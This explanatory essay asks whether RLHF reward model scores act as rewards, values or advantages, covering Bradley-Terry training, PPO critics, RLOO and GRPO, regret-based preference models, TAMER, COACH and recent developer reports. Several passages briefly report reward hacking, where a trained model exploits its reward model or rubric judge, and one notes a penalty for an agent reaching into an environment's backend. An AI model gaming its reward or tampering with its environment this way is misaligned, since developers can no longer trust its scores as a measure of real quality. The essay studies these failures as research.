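# Are language model reward models reward functions or value estimates?

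## Rewards, values and advantages, and how a reward model is trained

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. To train it, developers have people or another AI system pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and the network learns to give the better one the higher number. The developers then train a language model to write responses that get high numbers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists ChatGPT, Claude and Llama 3 among the models whose developers used some form of learning from preferences.

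Researchers disagree about what a reward model's output measures. In reinforcement learning terms, it may be a reward, which measures only the worth of the finished response. It may instead be an advantage, which measures how far the response falls short of the best one available, or a value, which forecasts everything that follows, including what the user does next. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, call the outputs "preference scores" to distinguish them from rewards in the technical sense. The word *score* alone also makes that distinction.

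### The basic quantities

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn from numerical feedback on their actions. A *state* is the situation the agent is in, and an *action* is what it does there. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. A language model is a policy in this sense because it gives a probability to every possible continuation of a text. After each action, the agent receives a *reward* from the environment, which is a number for that step alone, and moves to a new state. An *episode* is a sequence of these steps from a starting state to an end.

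The agent's aim is the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come:

G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0 only the present step's reward counts, and at γ = 1 every later reward counts in full.

Three further quantities are predictions about the return. The *state value* V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s onward. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the return it can expect after taking action a in state s, which equals the reward for that action plus the discounted value of the next state. The *advantage* is the difference between them, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). In chess, sacrificing a queen has a bad immediate effect but can have a high action value if checkmate follows.

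V, Q and A all depend on the policy being followed. A chess position that is worth a lot to a grandmaster may be worth little to a beginner. A star marks the best possible policy, so V* and Q* assume ideal play from then on. An ordinary policy's advantages average to zero over its own choices, so some can be positive. The optimal advantage A* is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. With its sign reversed, A* is called *regret*, which measures how much worse an action is than the best one.

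### What counts as a step

None of these quantities has a definite meaning for text until someone decides what a single step is.

One option is to treat each token, a word or word fragment, as an action. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, define the state as the prompt plus the tokens so far and the action as the next token. The reward is zero until the model produces its end-of-sequence token, when it receives the reward for the whole response. V is then the expected final reward given a partial response, and a token's advantage is how much that token changes this expected reward.

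A coarser option, called the *bandit setting*, treats the prompt as the state and the whole response as a single action that ends the episode. According to Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), whose statistical survey is also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many RLHF methods simplify the problem in this way and treat prompts as independent of one another. Because no further rewards follow the response, its action value equals its reward, and V is the average reward of the model's responses to that prompt.

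Brown and colleagues show that the token view and the response view are the same training problem when γ = 1, because the rewards for individual tokens add up to the reward for the whole response. Nearly every RLHF implementation sets γ to 1. Nathan Lambert explains in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is because the score rates the response as a whole, so discounting would shrink the contribution of some tokens with no principled justification.

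At the turn level, an action is again a whole response, but the user then replies or a tool returns its output, and the model acts again. The state is the conversation up to that point. Because a response can now affect later turns, its reward and its action value can differ. Lambert expects that discounting may matter again for agents that call tools, run code and browse the web, since those are distinct decisions with different long-term effects.

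### From comparisons to a score

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) developed the standard pipeline. Its best-known version comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI first fine-tuned a pretrained model on responses that people had written. Labellers from a team of about 40 contractors then ranked between four and nine model responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons, and the data for the reward model covered about 33,000 prompts. Labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so any method that learns from their choices has to allow for noise.

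The usual way to allow for it is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the chance that item i beats item j at pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Write each strength as e raised to a score, and the chance turns into a function of the difference in scores:

P(first preferred to second) = σ(score of first − score of second), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

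The function σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training a reward model means finding the scores that make the labellers' actual choices most probable, which is the same as minimising, on average over the comparisons,

loss = −log σ(score of chosen response − score of rejected response)

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. In the second case, the update moves the two scores towards the right order.

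The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to the score of every response to a given prompt leaves it unchanged. In statistical terms, as Liu and colleagues note, pairwise data can identify only differences in reward. Because the comparisons are always between responses to one prompt, the added constant may vary from prompt to prompt. Developers therefore set the zero point by convention. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* shifted the scores so that the reference summaries in its dataset averaged zero, and the InstructGPT team did the same with its labellers' demonstrations. A score of zero is not, by itself, evidence that a response is mediocre or that it is the best available.

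The network that produces the score is usually a language model whose final output layer has been replaced with a small linear layer. This layer turns the model's internal representation at one position into a number. Lambert and *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) both describe using the last token, which is where a left-to-right model has first processed the complete response. A developer can apply the same layer halfway through a sentence, but the loss never trains the score at that position, so experiments are needed to determine whether it means anything.

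### Training against the score

In the last stage the developers train the language model to raise its score, with a brake. The quantity to maximise is

average score − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

The reference model is the language model that this stage starts from. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's output distribution differs from the reference model's, and β sets how strongly that difference is penalized. The penalty is included because the reward model is imperfect. Liu and colleagues warn that without it, the language model may drift and exploit the reward model's weaknesses. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* adds that the penalty keeps outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. The problem has an exact mathematical solution, in which the reference model's probabilities are reweighted by the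 exponential of the score, but developers have to approach it through gradual updates.

InstructGPT's training environment was a bandit, which presented a prompt, took one response, returned the reward model's score and ended the episode. But proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that updated the model, works token by token, so it needs a reward for every token. Ivison and colleagues describe the usual method. Each token receives a KL penalty of β times the log-ratio of the trained model's probability for that token to the reference model's, and the last token also receives the score.

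For example, a three-token response with a score of 2.0 and KL penalties of 0.1, 0 and 0.2 has rewards of −0.1, 0 and 1.8. With no discounting, the returns from the first, second and third token onward are 1.7, 1.8 and 1.8. The only positive reward comes two steps after the first token, so PPO needs a way to judge unfinished responses.

A second network, the *critic* or value model, does this. It reads the prompt and the tokens so far and predicts the return from that point. It is trained by ordinary regression to reduce the squared gap between its prediction and the actual return. Subtracting the prediction from the actual return gives an estimate of the token's advantage, though in practice PPO uses a smoothed version. Training then makes a token more probable if the return was higher than the critic predicted, and less probable if it was lower.

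In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the critic was the same size as the reward model and started as a copy of its weights. It was a separate network from the language model so that early updates to the critic would not damage the language model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* uses a smaller reward model partly because very large ones were unstable, which would make them poor starting points for the critic. After the critic is initialized, the reward model's weights stay fixed, and it gives one number at the end of each response. The critic gives a number at every token and keeps learning from the language model's current outputs, so its target changes as the language model does.

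Some later algorithms do not use a critic. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Lambert also covers, samples several responses to a prompt and compares each response's score with the group's average to compute a single advantage for every token in that response. The score still serves as a reward.

Engineers have settled on using the score as a reward in PPO, with another network to estimate values. But the labellers' choices determine what the score measures, and they made their comparisons without knowing that rewards and values would be handled separately.

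### The clarifying question

For example, suppose a user asks an ambiguous question. The assistant can answer with a guess, which earns a reward of 0.5 and ends the exchange, or it can ask what the user meant. Asking earns −0.1, because it takes a little of the user's time, and leads to a state in which the question is clear. In that state, answering earns 1.0 and ends the exchange, while asking again earns another −0.1 and leaves the state unchanged. Each turn is one step, and there is no discounting.

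We can compute the values by working backwards. Once the question is clear, the assistant's best action is to answer, so V* is 1.0. Asking again at that point has an action value of −0.1 + 1.0 = 0.9. At the start, answering has an action value of 0.5, since nothing comes after it, and asking has an action value of −0.1 + 1.0 = 0.9. Asking is better, so V* at the start is 0.9. Subtracting V* from each Q* gives the optimal advantages.

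| State | Action | Immediate reward | Q* | A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | Answer at once | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Ambiguous question | Ask for clarification | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Clarified question | Answer | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Clarified question | Ask again | −0.1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |

The value of 0.9 for asking at the start assumes that the assistant will use the reply well. An assistant that asks again half the time, even when the question is clear, can expect only 0.9 from the clarified state, so its first clarifying question is worth 0.8. If the assistant does use the reply well, discounting by γ makes asking worth −0.1 + γ, which exceeds 0.5 only if γ is above 0.6. At γ = 0, the action values are the immediate rewards.

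Suppose a labeller compares the two opening moves. Answering immediately has a reward 0.6 higher than asking the clarifying question, but asking is 0.4 higher on both Q* and A*. The margin is the same for Q* and A* because V* is the same for both moves and cancels in the subtraction. A labeller whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model would pick the immediate answer about 65% of the time when judging by reward, and the clarifying question about 60% of the time when judging by Q* or A*.

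*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) shows formally that the same loss recovers a reward function if people's preferences reflect reward, and the optimal advantage function if their preferences reflect regret. What a reward model learns therefore depends on what people had in mind when they compared the responses. If reward and regret rank a guess and a clarifying question differently, the model learns whichever ranking the labeller used.

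## The view that the score is a reward for a finished response

Most engineers call the score a reward, and their training method supports the name. In the bandit setting, the episode ends with the response, so the response's reward, return and action value (Q) are the same number. *RAPID* (Huang, Anupam and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training small language models, states that in this one-step setting Q is "simply the reward".

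They also point out that this Q does not depend on the policy. Action values usually do, which is why the clarifying question was worth less to an assistant that might ask again. But nothing follows a finished response, so its value is the same whichever model wrote it. This fits the way developers freeze the reward model during PPO but keep retraining the critic. Lambert likewise treats the reward model as a replacement for the environment, which is the source of rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning.

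The reading can hold even if labellers think about regret when they choose. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* compares a model of preferences based on regret with one based on partial return, the sum of the rewards inside the stretch of behaviour that people are judging. The two models predict the same choices if both stretches start in the same state, every action has a single certain result, and both stretches end in terminal states, after which there is no more reward. The reason is visible in the formula for regret when results are certain:

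regret = V*(start) − (sum of rewards + V*(end))

V*(end) is zero at a terminal state. V*(start) is the same for both stretches, so it cancels when we subtract one regret from the other, and only the rewards remain.

Suppose two final answers to the ambiguous question earn rewards of 0.5 and 0.3. V* at the start is 0.9, so their regrets are 0.4 and 0.6, and the answers differ by 0.2 in both reward and regret. The clarifying question, which does not end the episode, ranks below both answers by reward but above them by regret.

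Two responses to the same prompt start in the same state. The transitions are deterministic, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text. Whether the two accounts agree therefore depends on whether the response ends the episode.

### Why one score per response may be enough

If only finished responses earn rewards, developers may not need a critic to judge unfinished ones. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Back to Basics* by simplifying PPO to REINFORCE, an older algorithm that treats the whole response as one action. It makes the response more probable if its score, after the KL penalty, is above a baseline, and less probable if it is below.

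Their preferred version, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), samples several responses to a prompt and computes each one's advantage by subtracting a baseline, the average score of the others, from its score. If four responses score 5, 3, 2 and 1, the first has a baseline of 2 and an advantage of 3. The response that scored 2 has a baseline of 3 and an advantage of −1. GRPO does much the same but uses the average of the whole group. As Huang and colleagues explain, the group average estimates V for that prompt. The score serves as Q, so the reward model has to supply only the score.

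Ahmadian and colleagues trained models of about 7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and to hold helpful and harmless dialogues, and used GPT-4 to judge the results. On summaries, RLOO with four samples beat the dataset's reference summaries 77.9% of the time, against 67.6% for PPO. On dialogue with a Llama model, the gap was larger, at 64.1% for RLOO and 32.0% for PPO. But PPO's dialogue responses averaged only 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for RLOO, so the PPO run may have gone wrong for reasons unrelated to the critic.

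A closer test compared plain REINFORCE with a version that treats each token as an action and learns a baseline for every partial response. On summaries, REINFORCE had a win rate of 70.7% and the token version 70.4%. On dialogue, the rates were 37.9% and 36.4% with a Pythia model, and 55.3% and 52.3% with Llama. Ignoring partial responses did not lower the win rate on these tasks.

A single score at the end of a response does not show which tokens earned it, but *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that this does not matter on average. The proof assumes that every token has a true reward that nobody can observe, and that the response's score is the sum of these rewards, possibly discounted.

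Suppose a three-token response has true rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Ideally, training would weight each token by the sum of the rewards from that token onward, which gives 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3. Training on the response's score instead weights all three tokens by 1.0. The excess weights are 0, 0.2 and 0.7, each the sum of the rewards for earlier tokens. Those rewards don't depend on which token the model chooses next, so their effect on the update averages out to zero. The expected update is therefore the same as if training had used the hidden token rewards.

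However, an average can hide a lot of noise. He et al. themselves expect PPO to have an advantage on reasoning tasks, where some partial solutions are far more promising than others and a single baseline for the whole response suits few of them. This expectation conflicts with the results in *Back to Basics*, but those came from short summaries and chat replies.

The theorem also assumes the point in dispute, that the score is the total of the rewards earned inside the response. It shows that such a score is enough to train on, but not that people's comparisons produce one. If labellers had factored in what they expected the user to do next, the same algorithm would still run normally on the resulting scores.

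### Four kinds of model

Lambert distinguishes preference reward models from three other networks that developers often build in nearly the same way.

| Model | Trained on | Output | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference reward model | Pairs of responses to one prompt, with the preferred one marked | One score for the whole response | Supplying the reward in RLHF |
| Outcome reward model | Single solutions, each marked correct or incorrect | At every token, the probability that the final answer is correct | Verifying, filtering and reranking solutions |
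| Process reward model | Reasoning steps, each marked correct, neutral or incorrect | A score at the end of each step | Scoring the intermediate steps of a solution |
| Value function (critic) | Returns from the current policy's own responses | At every token, the expected return from there on | Computing advantages during training |

Of the four models, only the preference reward model is trained only to score finished texts, which counts in favour of the reward reading. Lambert notes that it is still a preference reward model when each pair consists of a correct and an incorrect solution, because the loss still compares complete responses.

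Despite its name, an outcome reward model can produce value estimates. Lambert distinguishes it from a value function because it learns from a fixed set of labelled solutions, while a value function learns from the current policy's outputs. But developers copy the final label onto every token of the solution. Partway through a solution, the best possible prediction is therefore the probability that it will end correctly if the model that wrote the training data writes the rest. If a correct answer receives a reward of 1 and an incorrect one receives 0, that probability is a state value. At the last token, the answer is complete, and the output is a judgement of it.

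### Learned scores and automatic checks

Some training signals are plainly rewards. A program can run unit tests on code or compare a final answer with the known one, and the number it returns contains no forecast. Developers can replace a reward model with such a program without changing anything else in GRPO, since both return one number for a finished response. This is probably the main reason engineers think of a reward model's score as a reward.

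The two signals still differ in quality. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, observes that a program gives the same result every time and takes almost no compute, while a learned reward model is an approximation with flaws that the language model can find. A check also has a fixed zero, which a preference score lacks. A response that fails the tests gets 0 on every problem.

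*GSAR* (2026) measured how much performance is lost when a model approximates the reward for agents that operate a phone. The starting model completed 26.7% of tasks in the AndroidWorld benchmark. Training with a model-based reward raised this to 30.2%, and training with hand-written rules raised it to 32.8%, so the model-based reward produced a little over half the gain of the hand-written rules. Both signals scored each step of the task, so the comparison concerns the accuracy of the reward and doesn't test the view that the score is a reward for a finished response. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), by contrast, argues that training is robust to mistaken rewards.

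### What developers train on in 2026

Recent technical reports describe automatic checks wherever a task allows them. For other tasks, several developers have replaced the classic preference model with a generative reward model, a language model that reasons in writing before judging a response. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For the rest, DeepSeek dropped scalar reward models and trained the same network both to write responses and to grade them using rubrics (written lists of criteria).

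NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) favours generative reward models over Bradley-Terry ones because they generalise better, which reduces the risk of reward hacking, where a model raises its score without improving its work. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), training on automatically verifiable tasks is the main stage, followed by a stage for software engineering and finally RLHF to improve how the model follows instructions and interacts with users.

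Other developers combine several reward signals. *GLM-5* (2026) uses rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models. Its developers found that rules were precise but limited to what a rule can express, while outcome models were efficient but easier to exploit. A survey of rubrics, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes an experiment in which combining checks for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone.

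Automatic checks fit the terminal-reward view best, provided the task is over when the check runs. Rubrics fit it when their criteria describe the finished text. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), for instance, has a judge decide whether a research report satisfies each criterion fully, partially or not at all. A criterion such as "will help the user fix the problem" would require the judge to predict what happens after the response.

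Pairwise judges fit this view less well. For tasks without a check, *Step 3.5 Flash* compares each response with a fixed reference response and turns the result into a reward, which therefore depends only on the prompt and the response, as a reward should. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) instead compares every pair of responses that the model has sampled for a prompt. Its judge both scores each response for helpfulness and ranks the pair. To the extent that the ranking counts, a response gets a lower reward when the other samples are better. The signal therefore partly measures relative standing, which is closer to an advantage.

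DeepSeek first trains specialist models with GRPO. In the final stage, which needs no reward, it trains a single model to match the output distributions of more than ten of these specialists.

### Objections and replies

The score can be a reward even though it comes from a network that somebody trained. Critics can object that a reward comes from the environment, but people design those rewards too. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), for example, the reward for using tools is the share of required criteria that the agent meets, minus a term for prohibited content. An attempt to reach the environment's backend earns −0.25, a number that somebody chose and that still counts as a reward.

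The objection does show that the score is only an estimate, and that training against it can expose its errors. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The gains were mostly on criteria about whether something is present, such as completeness. Greater accuracy on a fixed test also does not guarantee a better training signal. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a language model trained against a specially trained reasoning judge peaked at 803 on a separate rating scale, then fell to 501. At that same point in training, a model trained against the off-the-shelf version of the judge scored 542.

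These problems are serious for anyone who relies on the score, but they do not favour interpreting it as a value or an advantage instead of a reward. The score can be a poor estimate of a reward and still be an estimate of one, and estimates of values and advantages can also be inaccurate.

A more specific difficulty is that the score's zero point is arbitrary, whereas a true reward would allow comparisons between responses to different prompts. This does no harm in single-response training. RLOO and GRPO subtract an average over responses to the same prompt, which removes any constant those responses share, and such a constant doesn't change the exact solution to the KL-regularised problem either. It matters when an episode contains several scored responses and can vary in length. If every score is 5 points higher, each extra turn earns 5 more points, and the model gains by prolonging the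 conversation. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* warns that the choice of constant can determine whether ending the task is desirable.

The hardest objection to answer is that users often reply, so a response may not end the conversation. The same paper describes training chatbots as if each response ended the exchange as "an unexplained decision", which amounts to setting the discount factor between turns to 0. Defenders can correctly answer that the exchange does end there in the training environment, but the labellers may still have been thinking about the rest of the conversation.

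A better defence limits the claim to tasks where the response is usually all that the user wanted, such as a summary or a solved equation. The labeller then has little else to judge, so it is very plausible that the score is a reward. This is much less plausible for a clarifying question or the first draft of a long document, whose worth depends largely on what happens next.

Comparisons between single responses also can't be used to infer the discount factor, which sets how much later turns count. The partial return of a single response is just its immediate reward, so the discount factor drops out of the loss and doesn't affect the scores. Anyone who reads those scores as rewards and wants to use them across a conversation has to choose the discount factor on other grounds.

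## The view that the score is an advantage

On the advantage view, labellers prefer whichever response comes closer to the best thing the assistant could have done. If so, their choices depend on regret, and a network that learns to predict those choices learns the optimal advantage A*, even if its developers call the output a reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposed this account of human choices and tested it on people. Its follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, applied the account to chatbots.

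### Two accounts of a preference

Both accounts describe how people compare *segments*, which are stretches of behaviour containing one or more actions. The usual account is that people prefer the segment with the higher partial return, the sum of the rewards inside it. The alternative is that they prefer the segment with the lower regret. Each account uses the logistic function σ to allow for noise:

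partial return: P(first preferred) = σ(rewards in first − rewards in second)

regret: P(first preferred) = σ(regret of second − regret of first)

A segment's regret is the sum of the regrets of its steps, so the second formula can also be written with advantages:

P(first preferred) = σ(advantages in first − advantages in second)

The follow-up paper illustrates the difference with an agent that loses 1 point for every step it takes until it reaches a goal. Two segments start on the same square and each last two steps. The agent walks away from the goal in one and towards it in the other. Both have a partial return of −2, so the first account predicts that people will split evenly between them.

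If the starting square is five steps from the goal, V* there is −5. Two steps in the wrong direction leave the agent seven steps away, where V* is −7, so the regret of that segment is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Two steps in the right direction leave it three steps away, where V* is −3, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The regret account predicts that people will choose the segment that moves toward the goal about 98% of the time.

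Partial return can even favour the worse behaviour. Knox and colleagues compare a car speeding towards a brick wall with a car that has just escaped a crash with a scrape. The first car has the higher partial return because only the second has lost any reward so far, but most people would probably say that the second is being driven better.

The accounts also differ in how they treat luck. A winning lottery ticket brings a large reward, but buying it was still a poor decision if tickets lose money on average. Regret depends on Q*, the expected return, so the win does not reduce it. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending partly on their training and the wording of the question.

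### Why the usual loss learns an advantage

Nothing in the Bradley-Terry loss refers to rewards. To make this explicit, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* writes both accounts as a single formula with an unspecified function g:

P(first preferred) = σ(sum of g over first − sum of g over second)

Here g is the reward if people judge by partial return, and A* if they judge by regret.

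For two responses to one prompt, the argument that regret-based choices produce A* has three steps. First, with enough data and a flexible enough network, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability of each choice equals how often labellers make it. Second, labellers who judge by regret prefer the first response with probability σ(A* of first − A* of second). Third, σ never gives the same output for two different inputs, so the predicted probabilities can match the labellers' choices only if the difference in scores equals the difference in A*.

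In the first section's example, labellers who judge by regret prefer the clarifying question to an immediate guess about 60% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.60/0.40 is about 0.4, so training puts the question's score about 0.4 above the guess's, which matches the gap in A*. More data from these labellers would not move the scores towards the rewards, because the network already predicts their choices correctly.

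The loss does not determine the scores' zero point, and Q* differs from A* only by V*, which is the same for every response to a prompt. Comparisons of single responses therefore cannot show whether the score is an advantage or an action value. To obtain A*, a developer would have to shift the scores for each prompt so that the best possible response gets zero.

This ambiguity does no harm to an agent that picks the highest-scoring action in each state. The follow-up paper recommends using a learned advantage this way rather than summing it over many steps as if it were a reward.

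### Testing the accounts on people

To find out which account describes people better, an experimenter has to know the true rewards. Knox and colleagues therefore invented a task and taught its rewards to participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs.

The participants judged how a delivery van drove on a 10-by-10 grid. The van gained 50 points for reaching the destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ended the episode. Each move lost it 1 point on ordinary road or 2 on brick. It also gained 1 point for a coin and lost 1 for a roadblock. The instructions gave these amounts in dollars. Participants drove the van themselves, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task or had not paid attention, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

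Regret predicted the choices better than partial return did. On held-out choices, its average loss was 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin flip. The regret model gave a typical choice a probability of about 57%, and the partial-return model gave it about 54%. Both models leave much of people's behaviour unexplained, but regret improved on guessing by nearly twice as much as partial return did.

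The researchers also found that, among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to favour the segment that had improved the van's position more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. If people cared only about the rewards inside a segment, the values of its start and end states would not have affected these choices.

They then learned reward functions from the human choices and checked how well a van would drive with each one. With training sets of about 18 to 90 choices, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often than the partial-return model. With about 180 or more, both models always did. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve the partial-return model's performance. Without that batch, it produced worse driving than moving at random.

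Knox and colleagues call a preference model *identifiable* if unlimited preferences that follow it are enough to recover a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. They prove that the regret model is identifiable and that, in several common situations, the partial return model is not.

One of their proofs uses a choice between a safe action that earns 0 and a gamble with an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, someone who judges by partial return and never makes a mistake ranks the win first, the safe action second and the loss last, so nobody can tell from those rankings whether the gamble is worth taking. Someone who judges by regret prefers the gamble whenever it is the better decision, even if it loses.

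Partial return also fails to identify the best policy when episodes vary in length, because of the arbitrary constant, and when each segment is a single action, because of the missing discount factor. Language model developers usually collect single-action comparisons. Identifiability is a reason to want people to judge by regret, but it doesn't show that they do. The evidence for that comes from the delivery task.

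### Training a chatbot one response at a time

The advantage view has the most to offer on the discount factor. If the score is a reward, training a chatbot one response at a time sets the discount factor between turns to 0, a value that the comparisons cannot justify. In the talk *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks*, Knox conceded that setting it to 0 "isn't necessarily wrong", since any choice is arbitrary under partial return, but called it counterintuitive.

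If the score is A*, the discount factor stops mattering. The best action in any state has an A* of exactly 0, so an agent that treats A* as its reward can expect at best 0 from all later turns:

Q* = A* now + γ × 0 = A* now

Every value of γ therefore gives the same ranking of responses, and maximising one response at a time already produces the best long-term behaviour.

In the example of the ambiguous question, a model that maximises immediate rewards guesses, because 0.5 is more than −0.1, and the total reward for the conversation is 0.5. A model that maximises A* asks for clarification, because 0 is more than −0.4. On the next turn it answers, because 0 is more than −0.1, and the total reward is 0.9. Neither model plans ahead, but the second does better because the labellers took the later turn into account.

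The slides for *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* therefore present the hypothesis that annotators choose by regret and engineers are applying the regret model without knowing it. If so, engineers would not need to change any code. The paper's preprint treats PPO's token-by-token updates as a way of finding a good response. The last token still receives the reward model's output, but that output is interpreted as an advantage.

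Both readings lead to the same code, so the success of chatbots is not evidence for either. They imply different methods only when developers do something new, such as comparing stretches of several turns or training with a discount factor above 0. Before training with such a discount factor, a developer who accepts the regret account would have to recover the underlying reward function. The known method for this needs a new estimate of the optimal advantage every time the learned reward changes, which would be hard to obtain for open-ended dialogue.

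The argument also depends on the star in A*, which assumes that the assistant will handle every later turn perfectly. Suppose a weak assistant earns only 0.4 when it answers the clarified question. Asking is then worth −0.1 + 0.4 = 0.3 for that assistant, less than the 0.5 from guessing, but A* is still higher for asking. Training on the later turns may fix the weakness, but until it does, the score rewards that assistant for the worse choice.

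### TAMER and COACH

The idea that people already consider the future when they give feedback is older than chatbots. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a method for training an agent in which a person watches it act and signals approval or disapproval. The agent learns to predict this feedback for each action in each state. It then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback, without trying to maximise the total over time.

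Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer considers an action's long-term effects before responding to it, so the feedback labels the action directly and planning on top of it would be unnecessary computation. They concluded that such feedback is not an exact replacement for a reward function. A survey, *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), classifies TAMER as treating feedback as the value of an action under a fixed, ideal policy.

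MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, challenged the assumption that the standard is fixed. They asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. In the first two episodes, one group saw the dog behave badly, another saw it behave acceptably, and another saw it behave well. In the third episode, every group saw it behave acceptably. People rated each step from −50 to 50.

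The first step of the third episode was the same in every group, but its average rating was 9.8 after bad behaviour, −18.3 after acceptable behaviour and −10.8 after good behaviour. People apparently judged the step against what they had come to expect from the dog. An advantage over the learner's current policy behaves like this, because V rises as the learner improves and the same action receives less praise. MacGlashan and colleagues built this into COACH, an algorithm that updates the agent using the feedback directly as the advantage.

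COACH's advantage differs from A*, which measures every action against ideal behaviour. Part of this difference disappears for a reward model, because the learner's average performance is the same for two responses to one prompt and cancels when a labeller compares them. The remaining difference is whether the labeller imagines an ideal assistant or the actual one handling the rest of the conversation.

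*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) tested how well algorithms learn when the feedback is not the kind they assume. Its simulated trainers gave rewards, advantages or information about the right policy. A version of COACH and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned well from all three. TAMER did badly with rewards, as expected of an algorithm that ignores future rewards. It also struggled with advantages, although MacGlashan and colleagues had earlier seen it succeed with them.

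Adding up feedback can also fail. In further work on TAMER, Knox and Stone found that people tend to give positive feedback, so an agent that maximises the total may go round in circles collecting praise and never finish the task. According to the survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the central theoretical contribution of this line of work is the recognition that human feedback is not an ordinary reward.

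### Do labellers know the best response?

Critics of the regret account say it assumes evaluators know too much. *SP3O* (2026), a paper on learning from preferences without a reward model, objects that evaluators would have to understand how the environment works to estimate an advantage. It proposes an intermediate model that includes a version of the action value but makes weaker assumptions about what evaluators know.

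Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people can recognise optimal behaviour, and that this assumption is weaker where people lack expertise. They designed the delivery task so that bad driving was easy to spot but the best route was usually hard to find, and regret still predicted choices better. But their participants had studied the rules and practised driving, whereas someone comparing two answers about tax law may have had no such preparation.

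The objection is weaker than it looks for pairs of single responses. V* cancels when their advantages are compared, so a labeller only needs to predict which response leads to a better result, without knowing the best possible response. That prediction can still be wrong. If a labeller cannot tell that a plausible plan will fail three steps later, they will rate it too highly, and the reward model will learn the mistaken advantage.

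Developers might try to change how people judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three ways to do this, mostly with the delivery task. They displayed each path's partial return or regret beside it, taught people to calculate one of the two, or changed only the question. In the third, they asked either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage judgement by partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage judgement by regret.

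| Intervention | Moved choices towards partial return? | Moved choices towards regret? |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching people to calculate it | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching it, then switching to a new task | Yes | No |
| Changing the question | Slightly | Not significantly |

The failure with the new task matters most for language, since nobody can teach annotators the true reward of every conversation. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second task exhausted people, who reported more trouble concentrating. The untrained group's choices were also already close to the regret model, and fitted it better than the choices of people trained in partial return fitted the partial return model. The researchers suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead of arithmetic.

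These groups were small, with nine or ten people in each condition except when the number was displayed, but the results show that the meaning of a preference depends partly on the instructions. Scores may be closer to rewards if annotators are asked which answer is better as it stands, and closer to advantages if they are asked which answer shows better judgement.

### Evidence from language models

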